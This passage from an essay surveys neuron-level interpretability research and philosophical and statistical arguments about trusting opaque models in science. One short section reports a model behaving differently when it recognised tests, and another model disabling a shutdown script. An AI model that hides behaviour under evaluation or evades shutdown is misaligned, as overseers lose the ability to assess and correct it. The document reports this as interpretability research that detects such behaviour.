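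But the reconstructions were poor. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders into a language model made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thought this seemed true but said that converting worse predictions into an equivalent amount of computation was hard to do well. Either way, the list of features left out a good deal of what the model did, and nobody could identify what was missing.

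### The case that neurons were readable all along

Some researchers had kept studying neurons. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely using neurons as using autoencoder features. They used neurons to trace circuits, the sets of connected parts that produce a behaviour, without first training a second model.

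In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, made a much broader claim. Cammarata had helped to find some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks researchers misread it. The essay calls itself a working hypothesis. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that

- about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots
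- about 7% have two related jobs
- about 2–4% are not yet understood.

A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since, so the jump from 1.7% to 90% does not measure how much cleaner networks have become. Cammarata also warns that the percentage depends on how much weak activity one includes and what counts as a single thing.

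Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's new functions develop from its earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call this an arbitrary mixture. Under superposition, a network packs unrelated concepts into a neuron to save space, so there should be no path from one concept to the next during training. Cammarata reports finding such paths in every neuron traced through training.

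Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, the image model in which researchers had first studied circuits, with architectural improvements that other people had introduced to help deep layers learn. He kept the size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original network, but 99–100% were in the new one. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. In the small versions, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in the large ones different neurons responded to different kinds. This counts against superposition, at least for this type of network, because under superposition a shortage of neurons would push unrelated concepts into the same neuron.

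People are good at finding connections, which is one reason for caution. Cat faces and the fronts of cars are both roughly symmetrical, with two shiny round things near the top, and a sympathetic judge might call them related. A fair test would show judges real combinations mixed with random ones, without telling them which were which. Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, also offers interpretability products for language models and the life sciences, so it benefits if customers believe that networks are readable. That is a reason to want tests by other groups, though it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong.

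*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) provides some contrary evidence. It compared neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with principal components, which are the combinations of neurons along which activations vary most. The principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier for people to understand. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is an old design, like the original InceptionV1, but that would imply that neurons are readable only in suitably designed networks.

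Linsefors (2026) suggests in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that both sides may be partly right. All the neurons in a model write to the same residual stream, so Linsefors expects compression there, where the need for it is greatest. If the neurons were also in superposition, the interference would add too much noise. Linsefors also cites a method that divided a network's parameters into parts and yielded fewer active parts than there are neurons. If a network has fewer functions than neurons, no neuron has to serve unrelated ones.

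### How many neurons matter at once

A month after the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested some of its claims in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Many neurons are slightly active on almost any text, so they seem to respond to everything. This matters less if weak activity has little effect on the output. The paper checked this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In each layer, the researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

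If the loss was initially 2, this lowers the typical probability of the correct next token from 13.5% to 12.8%. The average change is small, but the loss could rise much more on some tokens. If the whole increase fell on 1% of tokens, the loss on those would rise by 5.8, and the probability of the correct token would fall by a factor of about 330.

These figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test kept the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. In the four families of ordinary ("dense") models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the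 number it needed was still about 20 times as high.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The group also found that Goodfire's model looks sparser than it is. It has a shared expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. When all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12%.

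Neurons in an expert can also look selective because the router sends them only certain tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested.

The study's results don't fully support its title. A model could need 286,000 neurons per token even if each neuron had one clear function. The group plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90% figure.

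### Whether the descriptions fit

Tigges and colleagues also tested the jobs themselves. They had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each, then measured what another model could do with the descriptions.

Given a description of a neuron, that model could distinguish, with 95% accuracy, between random text and passages in which the neuron fired. This would be less useful in practice than it sounds, because most neurons are rarely very active. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000 and the model misclassifies 5% of each kind of passage. For every passage it flagged correctly, it would flag about 50 incorrectly.

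In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which makes the model's predictions slightly worse, and then put back activations that the other model had guessed, token by token, from the description alone. In passages where the neuron was highly active, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are strong evidence that the descriptions capture something real about individual neurons, but they don't measure how the errors would add up if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. For example, one neuron usually responds to Colorado but, in rare cases, responds to tornadoes.

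Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for questions about the Gospel of John. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description based only on what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

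In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This agrees with Cammarata's picture but is a narrower measurement, because a neuron can respond to many unrelated inputs and still rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once, as the "John" neuron does.

Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Shone and Dunlap also found that these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so someone could read the fact from the network but would have to look in many places. Researchers had taken the need to change so many neurons as a sign that facts were spread across the network in an unreadable form.

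### Naming parts and predicting behaviour

We could label every neuron correctly and still not know what the model will do, because the labels would not show how the neurons work together. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes this point in a reply to Goodfire. Researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate unseen harmful behaviour, so an explanation should let us predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations. The reply suggests asking whether we learn more about the model's behaviour from an explanation than from the prompt, and testing this on gibberish, on invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to get around safety training.

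Shone and Dunlap provide some evidence on practical uses. Neurons chosen for their apparent functions detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had trained into models and hidden. This is a kind of prediction, since the auditor learned about the model's behaviour from its internals.

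Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it was giving up full reverse-engineering as its goal and would work on narrower problems with measurable results. The team was disappointed with progress toward full reverse-engineering, including its own. Sparse autoencoders had reconstruction errors that showed no sign of going away. The team had also predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not. Autoencoders were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

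The team's main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%, but the model had become good at recognizing tests. Researchers computed the difference between the activations produced by two contrasting prompts, and subtracted this "evaluation awareness" direction while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. The researchers could interfere with the model's recognition of tests without knowing how it worked. Nanda (2025) notes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

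Sometimes the team could explain a model's behavior from its written reasoning, without examining its internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied.

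One commenter on the post objected that it is nearly impossible to predict the uses of the most important breakthroughs, such as Newton's and Darwin's, and that favouring work expected to be useful within ten years steers people away from them. The team agreed that some researchers should do basic science and called full reverse-engineering "one bet among several". In the announcement, the team gave superposition as one reason for thinking that full reverse-engineering was far out of reach. The later neuron results of 2026 weakened that reason but not the others, such as the growing complexity of models that use tools over many steps.

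### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability research has the same problem and worse ones.

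In one study, researchers replaced all the weights of BERT, a language model, with random numbers, then gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. They looked for correlations between its activations and whether the review was positive. Several passed the usual test of significance, which gives a false result one time in 20 when there is no real correlation. At that rate, 200 tests would give about ten false results. The standard correction for multiple tests accounts for this.

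Then they trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict a review's sentiment from the network's activations. It did better than chance, and the correction does not help here, because the activations do contain information about sentiment. Different words produce different activations even in a random network, so the probe can learn which activations go with words like "awful". This does not show that the network computes sentiment. Other researchers have found that sparse autoencoders also produce apparently meaningful features when applied to untrained language models, so finding such features in a trained network is weak evidence that training put them there.

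Experiments that switch parts off are better but can mislead in another way. Suppose a network gives the right answer if either neuron A or neuron B is active, and normally both are. Switching off either one alone changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. If we instead keep only A, the answer is still right, and we might conclude that A is the mechanism. Someone who kept only B would conclude, on equally good evidence, that B is. We have to switch off both to find the true arrangement. Large networks have many such backups, and for this reason Méloux and colleagues think that most common interpretability questions have no unique answer.

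Their remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network an explanation e is supposed to answer, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measure errors. The quality of e is then

L(e) = the average error of e's answers over the chosen questions

In the example, "A is the mechanism" has no error if we ask only what happens when A alone remains. Also asking what happens when B alone remains reveals an error. If several explanations do equally well on all the questions, researchers should report all of them, just as a statistician reports a range of plausible values for an average.

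They should also repeat the analysis on networks that cannot contain the mechanism, such as copies with randomized weights. If a probe were 85% accurate on the trained network and 70% accurate on random ones, training could account for only 15 percentage points. Twenty random copies are enough for a basic test, because if training made no difference, the trained network would score higher than all 20 with a probability of 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

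All of this is ordinary statistics. Scientists in other fields have used control groups and confidence intervals for generations, and psychologists adopted stricter versions after many of their findings failed to replicate. Interpretability researchers are in a better position than most, because they can make as many control networks as they like. Only the object of study is new, as it was when theorists used old mathematics to build learning mechanics.

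Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take a more ambitious view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They propose that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. Méloux and colleagues reply to such views that anyone looking for the one true explanation needs evidence that singles it out, and so has the most reason to check for rival explanations. This seems right, and one can accept it while still believing that a true explanation exists.

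By these standards the neuron results are uneven. Cammarata's 90% is a single estimate without a range, and it depends on how one counts. Running the same audit on an untrained copy of the model would be informative. Tigges and colleagues do compare neurons with random directions, and their replacement test is hard to pass by accident. An untrained model predicts no better than chance, so there is no damage to repair. The same standards apply to newer tools, such as the one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which describes activations in sentences whose fluency makes them easy to believe.

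### How long a full description would be

The argument that networks are mysterious in principle depends on the premise that a trained network has no accurate description people could use. The work of 2026 makes this less plausible, because most neurons in several large models seem to have recognizable functions. Nobody knew in advance that training would produce such parts. The premise may be false for the retrained InceptionV1, since Cammarata claims to understand most of that network and lets anyone browse it. But one person's sense of understanding doesn't establish this. A better test would be whether somebody else can predict the network's mistakes from the descriptions.

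For language models, the description is long. According to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that catalogues the effects of pushing single neurons, Qwen3-8B has 442,368 neurons with two poles each, or 884,736 poles in total. At ten words per pole, a full list would run to almost nine million words, or about 90 long novels. If 2–4% of poles were unexplained, as Cammarata estimates for a larger model, the list would have about 18,000 to 35,000 gaps.

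Only some neurons matter for any one token, but the set changes from token to token, so sparsity does not let a reader skip many neurons overall. Even for one token in the largest Gemma 3 model, reading about the 286,000 neurons that matter, at a minute each, would take more than two years of full-time work.

A long description can still be usable if it is well organized, as the software for the ATLAS simulations is. A list of neurons doesn't group them into larger parts. Circuits could supply some of that organization, and Arora and colleagues' finding that circuits can be sparse is encouraging, but each circuit covers only a particular behaviour. Méloux and colleagues cite studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting components, so each part of an organized description would also have to be simple.

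On this evidence, large language models probably have no description that is short, accurate and complete. They seem to have a long, approximate one made of understandable parts, which researchers can use to answer some specific questions. AI agents already write most of the entries in this description, and they will probably do most of the reading too. A person who asks such an agent why a model gave a certain answer may get a correct explanation without being able to check it against the description's other nine million words.

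## Whether scientists may rely on a model they cannot read

A biologist who uses a trained network to classify cells will probably never have a usable description of how it does so. There is a short argument that the biologist should not publish the results:

1. A scientific result needs a justified method.
2. To justify a method, scientists must know how its outputs depend on its inputs.
3. Scientists do not know this about deep networks.
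4. So the outputs of deep networks cannot support scientific results.

Some philosophers come close to accepting this. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) quotes John Symons and Ramón Alvarado, who think that a computer simulation without empirical evidence, good engineering and established theory behind it risks becoming "little more than unmoored speculation".

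Premise 3 is weaker than it was a few years ago, since researchers can now describe many individual neurons. But a nine-million-word description is little help to a biologist with limited time, so we can assume the premise holds for most uses. The argument then depends on the other two premises.

### Trusting a method for its results

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, reject premise 2. They wrote about computer simulations, and Buijsman and Durán later applied the idea to machine learning. It comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism:

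If S's belief in p at time t results from m, then S is justified in believing p at t.

Here S is a person, p is a claim about the results of a simulation, and m is a reliable simulation. S does not have to know what happens inside m.

Goldman's example was an espresso machine. Suppose half the machines in a shop make a good cup 95% of the time and the other half only 20% of the time. A customer picks one at random and gets three good cups in a row. The probability that it is one of the better machines is now about 99%, even though the customer has not opened it.

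Taken literally, the definition lets S be justified without having any reason to think m reliable. Goldman accepted this, but Durán and Formanek want an account that explains why scientists bother to test their software. They therefore add that scientists need reasons for trusting a method, and that those reasons need support too. They admit that they cannot say where this chain ends. (Nobody else has an agreed answer either, so this is hardly a special problem for computers.)

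They list four sources of such reasons:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its output with measurements.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether different models agree. Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one of which represented individual people and the other whole populations. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. The population model infected a share of people that was larger by 5 to 10%, because it assumed that people mix evenly.
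- **A history of earlier successes and failures** with the same techniques.
- **Expert knowledge**, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak on its own.

Verification does not carry over well to networks. Nobody wrote the rule that a trained network follows, so its answers can only be checked against the world, and scientists have to rely mostly on validation. Buijsman and Durán also concede that the account does not tell scientists how to weigh the four sources, or for what range of cases a model is reliable. They discuss a network that replaced part of a climate model and did well on its test data. Although it was meant for studying climate change, it could not handle sea-surface warming of more than 4°C, which was outside its training data.

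Still, the history of science supports the reliabilists. Doboszewski and Elder point to Ian Hacking's discussion of microscopes, which biologists used for two centuries before Ernst Abbe explained in the 1870s how they form an image. *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022) adds that Galileo kept improving his telescopes although seventeenth-century astronomers had no adequate theory of refraction, and that alchemists tested for acids with litmus centuries before anyone had the concept of pH.

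If premise 2 were true, Galileo would not have been justified in believing that Jupiter has moons. It is much more plausible that the premise is false. Scientists need evidence that a method is reliable for their purpose, and knowing how it works is only one way to get that evidence.

### Suggesting an idea and testing it

Premise 1 also covers less than it seems to. Since Hans Reichenbach in 1938, philosophers of science have distinguished how people arrive at a hypothesis from the evidence that it is true. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede argues that a network can help people arrive at a hypothesis without anyone having to justify the network's outputs, and gives two cases.

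One example comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians suspected a link between certain geometric measurements of a knot and an algebraic quantity called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then calculated that three of the measurements affected its accuracy most. They combined these three into a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured how it was related to the signature. A computer search turned up counterexamples, so they revised the conjecture and proved the new version. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so if the network had been wrong, the mathematicians would only have lost time.

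The other case is predicting where aftershocks will follow an earthquake. Predictions are scored by the probability that a place that had an aftershock ranks above one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5. The best existing theory scored 0.583 and a network scored 0.85. The network's map of likely aftershocks looked very different from the theory's. Researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three of them, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation. Geophysicists had not thought these quantities relevant.

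This case is less clear-cut than the knot case. A quantity that accounts for the network's predictions accounts for aftershocks only to the extent that the network is right, so someone still has to compare the quantity with real aftershocks. Duede's point still holds, because the evidence for the new theory is then the aftershocks and the physics.

There are also uses in between, where people can check what a network finds but not what it misses. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (Scorzato 2024) gives compliance work as an example. Doboszewski and Elder describe a scientific one, in which researchers trained a network on asteroid trails that volunteers had marked in Hubble space telescope images. The network picked out 2,487 more possible trails, and the scientists confirmed 1,701 of them by further analysis. Nobody needs to trust the network to accept those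 1,701. But estimating how many asteroids crossed Hubble's view also requires knowing how many trails the network missed, and nobody can learn that by checking the ones it flagged.

Sometimes the network's output is itself the finding, as when a biologist uses a network to get the shape of a protein. Duede accepts that opacity is a problem in such cases.

### Instruments and experts

In the paper on instruments and agents, Duede looks for grounds for trusting the output of a model that scientists cannot read. Networks with the same test score can behave very differently in use, so a good score is not enough. Scientists already trust instruments and experts on other grounds, and perhaps one of those grounds could also justify trusting networks.

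Some instruments work through a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks an electron loose from a gas, that electron frees others, and the resulting charge is large enough to detect. Such processes work under the right conditions whether or not the user understands them, so an early astronomer could reasonably trust a telescope. Duede argues that no comparable process connects a network's answer to the world, because a mathematical function produces the answer.

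Scientists rely on theory to justify trusting other instruments, such as simulations. They trust a simulation because they know its equations and why its method of solving them works. They can also write out a network's function in full, but they do not know what principle it follows or when that principle applies.

Scientists cannot trust a network in the way they trust an expert. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician vouches for it, but that trust is reasonable only because somebody has examined the proof. Even if a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can examine them. Duede concludes that scientists can be justified in relying on networks, but on grounds that philosophers have not yet described. Duede thinks the most promising way to start is to run experiments on the networks themselves.

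Both comparisons work better than Duede suggests. A trained network gives the same output for the same input about as dependably as mercury expands when heated. A thermometer is easier to trust mainly because it has one input and responds to it smoothly. Someone who checks it at a dozen temperatures can be confident about the temperatures in between. A CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 inputs, and Scorzato notes that changes too small for a person to see can make a classifier give a wrong answer with over 99% confidence. No practical number of checks covers all the gaps between tested images, so the difference from a thermometer is enormous, though it looks like one of degree.

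Human experts cannot always give reasons either. The volunteers who spotted asteroid trails probably could not have written down a rule for telling a trail from a scratch. We trust them because their answers turn out to be right, and a reliabilist would say we can trust a network for the same reason.

### Counting assumptions

Scorzato objects to relying on test scores for a different reason. Data alone never determine what will happen next, because many curves can pass through the same points and differ elsewhere, as Wilson's polynomials do. An estimate of how wrong one curve might be therefore depends on which other curves we take seriously.

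In established sciences, researchers roughly agree on which rival models to take seriously, and can use those models to estimate their uncertainty. Scorzato argues that nobody can list the serious rivals to a neural network. A model's assumptions include everything needed to reproduce its predictions. In physics, that may be a few equations, with constants that many other experiments support. For a network, it means all the parameters, or the starting weights and the training data, because nobody has shown which of these details are harmless to change. With that many assumptions, a network has far too many possible variations for researchers to sort through.

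This demand is more reasonable than premise 2. Physicists can't follow their simulations step by step, so Scorzato does not ask that of anyone. But they know the equations, and they know that details such as the random seed make no difference. If researchers could establish something similar about training, a short list of assumptions would be enough.

Scientists can partly test this by retraining a network and seeing what changes. When Göring and colleagues retrained a network on less data, almost all its answers stayed the same, which suggests that many details matter less than Scorzato fears, at least for familiar kinds of picture. Testing a model on randomly drawn new cases also gives an error rate without counting the model's assumptions. Scorzato answers that nobody can be sure future cases will resemble past ones, but this is equally true for models with three parameters.

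### An old claim about new methods

Much of the worry about networks assumes that they work without theory. Boge, for example, says that a simulation starts from a conception of the thing under study, while deep learning starts from a conception of the data. Mieke Boon concludes that machine learning and "real science" do different jobs.

Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, thinks this mistakes bad practice for the nature of the method. The biologists Richard Levins and Richard Lewontin made a similar complaint about ordinary statistics in 1985, criticizing colleagues who used regression and principal components in the belief that data would "speak to them" without any theory. A much-quoted 2008 article in *Wired* made the same promise about big data. Andrews replies that nobody can generalize from observations without assumptions, since even counting two events as instances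 of the same thing requires a concept of that thing.

AlphaFold 2, the network that predicts how proteins fold, is the main example of success. Its makers put biology into every stage:

- They gave it the aligned sequences of related proteins. If two positions in a protein tend to change together over the course of evolution, they may well touch in the folded shape.
- They designed the loss to penalize chemically impossible bonds.
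- They judged the results against shapes that other scientists had found by experiment.

Andrews's example of failure comes from studies of gene activity in single cells. Researchers measure thousands of genes, use software to compress the measurements into a two-dimensional plot, and look for groups of similar cells in the plot. Supporters like the procedure because it seems free of human preconceptions. In 2021, Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on a shape they already knew. The shape was unrecognizable in the plot, which also showed groups that did not exist.

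No deep network was involved, and anyone could read the software's formulas. So understanding the steps of a method does not guarantee that it is reliable. The test that exposed the problem required only a known input and a check of the output, which is the kind of evidence that reliabilists recommend.

Andrews argues convincingly that theory-free science is a myth, but this does less to answer the sceptic, because we can know what theory went into AlphaFold without knowing what rule it learned. Buijsman and Durán quote two structural biologists who point out that AlphaFold can predict a shape for a single haemoglobin chain that would never exist on its own, or without the iron-containing haem group the protein carries. AlphaFold learned what folded proteins look like without learning the energies that make them fold, and its makers' knowledge of biology is only a partial guide to where that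 will matter.

### Accepting a picture of a black hole

The Event Horizon Telescope is a group of radio telescopes around the world that together have about the resolution of a dish as wide as the Earth. Each pair of telescopes supplies a small part of the information in an image, and very different images fit the same data. Algorithms fill the gaps by assuming, for instance, that the image is fairly smooth. The work takes years. The picture of the black hole M87* released in 2019 used data from 2017, and the one based on 2018 data did not appear until 2024. Machine learning could speed this up, so Doboszewski and Elder ask when astronomers should accept an image from a method they cannot follow.

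They set three conditions for observing known black holes at a resolution astronomers have already reached. The training data must cover a wide range of physical possibilities, researchers must track possible biases, and the method must pass tests on questions other methods have already answered. A cosmology project shows why the range of training data matters. A model learned to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10% from a single galaxy, but it failed on galaxies from another group's simulations.

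Doboszewski and Elder add that for anything new, such as a finer resolution, the results must agree with those of independent methods. The telescope's scientists already work this way with ordinary algorithms. Most of their images of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy showed a ring. They trust the ring but not the bright spots on it, because the positions of the spots varied with the method.

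It is essential that the methods' errors be independent. Suppose each of three methods has a 10% chance of producing a ring that isn't there. If their errors are independent, all three will do so one time in 1,000. If they share a single source of error, all three could do so one time in ten.

The positions in this debate would ask for different things before accepting an image from an opaque network:

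| Position | What it would require |
|---|---|
| The sceptical argument | An account of how each feature of the image depends on the telescope data |
| Durán and Formanek | Accurate results on known test images, agreement with other methods, and reasons to trust those checks |
| Duede on discovery | Nothing more, if the image only suggests a hypothesis that astronomers then test in another way |
| Duede on instruments | Experiments on the network that show when it fails |
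| Scorzato | A list of the assumptions that affect the image, and a comparison with serious rivals |
| Andrews | An open statement of the theory built into the data and the method, and a check against known cases |

A method called PRIMO is a good test case. It uses machine learning but no deep network, so its algorithm is less opaque than the others. It learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes how fine details tend to go with coarse ones, and it produced an image of M87* about twice as sharp as the original. The extra detail is finer than the telescope can resolve, so it comes largely from the simulations.

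PRIMO could still reconstruct black-hole images after training on random blobs instead of simulations, though less efficiently. This is some evidence in its favour, but it supports the coarse features of the images more than the fine ones. PRIMO also cannot independently confirm the 2019 picture, because its simulations assumed a mass for the black hole that came partly from the same data. The simulations are a bigger worry for the black hole in our own galaxy, since none of them matches all eleven observational constraints that astronomers have tested. A method trained on them could reproduce their mistakes, however transparent it was.

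Doboszewski and Elder would not rely on PRIMO's extra detail, and it would be hard to accept as a finding on any of the other positions. No finer image exists to validate it against, and no independent method reaches the same resolution. The detail could still be useful in the way Duede describes. Astronomers have proposed adding a telescope in orbit, which would give the array finer resolution, and PRIMO's image is a prediction of what they would see.

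## What statistical checks guarantee in scientific use, and where they fail

Unlike astronomers judging PRIMO's extra detail, most scientists who use a network can collect some cases for which they know the right answer. They can then measure the network's errors without looking inside it, as reliabilists recommend. These measurements come with statistical guarantees that hold for any model, but only under conditions that scientists often fail to meet.

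### Testing on fresh cases

Suppose a network mislabels 5% of 10,000 cells that it did not train on. If those cells are a random sample of the cells the biologist wants to study, the sample's error rate differs from the true rate only by luck. The typical size of the difference is

√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 10,000) = 0.0022

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.4 percentage points, on either side of the measured 5% error rate, so the true error rate is probably between 4.6% and 5.4%. The formula doesn't depend on how the network works, and would be the same for a random forest or a student using a microscope.

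With only 100 cells, the margin would be 4.3 points instead of 0.4. If the event of interest is rare, even a large test may contain too few examples of it. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) discusses a model for predicting civil wars that scored 0.85 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war, and the 95% interval for the score ran from 0.66 to 0.95. The model was not significantly better than the ones it was reported to beat. Kapoor and Narayanan closely examined 12 studies of civil war, and nine of them compared models without any significance test or estimate of uncertainty.

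### A range for each prediction

A held-out test gives one error rate for the whole model. A scientist may also want to know how far a particular prediction could be off. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the 1990s, turns any model's single answers into ranges:

1. Set aside n cases with known answers that the model did not train on.
2. Measure how far the model's prediction was from the truth in each.
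3. Choose the share of misses to accept, α. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, report the prediction plus or minus that error.

For example, a network might predict the temperature at which a protein unfolds. With 19 test proteins and α set at 10%, the position is (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so the margin is the second-largest of the 19 errors. If that error is 3°C and the network predicts 61°C for a new protein, the range is 58°C to 64°C.

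The range contains the true value with a probability of at least 90% if the new protein comes from the same source as the other 19. In that case, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 errors are ranked from smallest to largest. The range contains the true value whenever the new error is in one of the first 18 places, and 18 ÷ 20 is 90%. This guarantee holds for any model, but a bad model produces ranges too wide to be useful.

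The same procedure works when the network predicts classes. The error is then one minus the probability the network gives to the correct class, and the result is a list of classes, such as "ship or airplane", instead of a range.

The 90% is an average over all kinds of cases. Suppose a tenth of the proteins come from microbes that live in hot springs, and the margin covers only half of those. The overall rate is still 90% if the margin covers 94.4% of the others, so a researcher who studies hot springs and relies on the 90% figure would be badly misled.

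The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of test proteins. If each set had just 19 proteins, about one set in 12 would give a margin that covers fewer than 80% of new proteins. With 1,000 proteins per set, this would almost never happen.

### Correcting a count

Scientists often care less about individual cases than about a total, such as the share of galaxies that have spiral arms. A network can label far more pictures than people can, but its mistakes may not cancel out. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many machine labels with a few reliable ones:

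estimate = average prediction − average of (prediction − truth)

The first average covers the cases without reliable labels, and the second covers the cases that have them.

Suppose a network labels 10,000 images and reports that 40% are positive. People then label 500 other images from the same source. The network wrongly labels 7% of these 500 images positive and 3% negative, so it overstates the share of positives by 4 points. The corrected estimate is 36%.

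The margin of error has two parts. The network's mistakes have a variance of 0.07 + 0.03 − 0.04² = 0.0984, measured on 500 images, and its predictions have a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, measured on 10,000. The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.0984 ÷ 500 + 0.24 ÷ 10,000) = 0.029

or 2.9 points. If 36% of the hand-labelled images are positive, those labels alone would give a margin of 4.2 points. Getting it down to 2.9 without the network would take about 1,040 hand labels. Someone who simply trusted the network would report 40% plus or minus 1 point, which is more precise and probably wrong.

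The correction also removes a bad network's bias, but using one may not be worthwhile. If the network wrongly called 15% of the images positive and 11% negative, it would still overstate the share by 4 points. The corrected estimate would have a margin of error of 4.6 points, so the researchers would do better to ignore the network.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on six real datasets and counted how many reliable labels a researcher would need to reach a statistically significant conclusion.

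| Topic | Model | Labels needed with predictions | Labels needed without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein modifications | AlphaFold | 316 | 799 |
| Spiral galaxies | Image classifier | 189 | 449 |
| Gene expression | Transformer | 764 | 900 |
| Amazon deforestation | Image classifier | 21 | 35 |
| Health insurance | Boosted trees | 5,569 | 6,653 |
| Income | Boosted trees | 177 | 282 |

In every case, treating the predictions as real measurements gave an interval that missed the true value. The protein example tested whether certain chemical modifications are more common in the parts of proteins that have no fixed shape, and trusting AlphaFold's predictions greatly overstated the link.

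Survey statisticians have long used the method's formula for averages, which they call the "difference estimator". Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) confirmed that the resulting intervals are valid. It also found that an earlier correction, published by Wang and others in 2020, gives invalid intervals unless the model meets very strong conditions, such as predicting the true average outcome for every input.

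### What the guarantees assume

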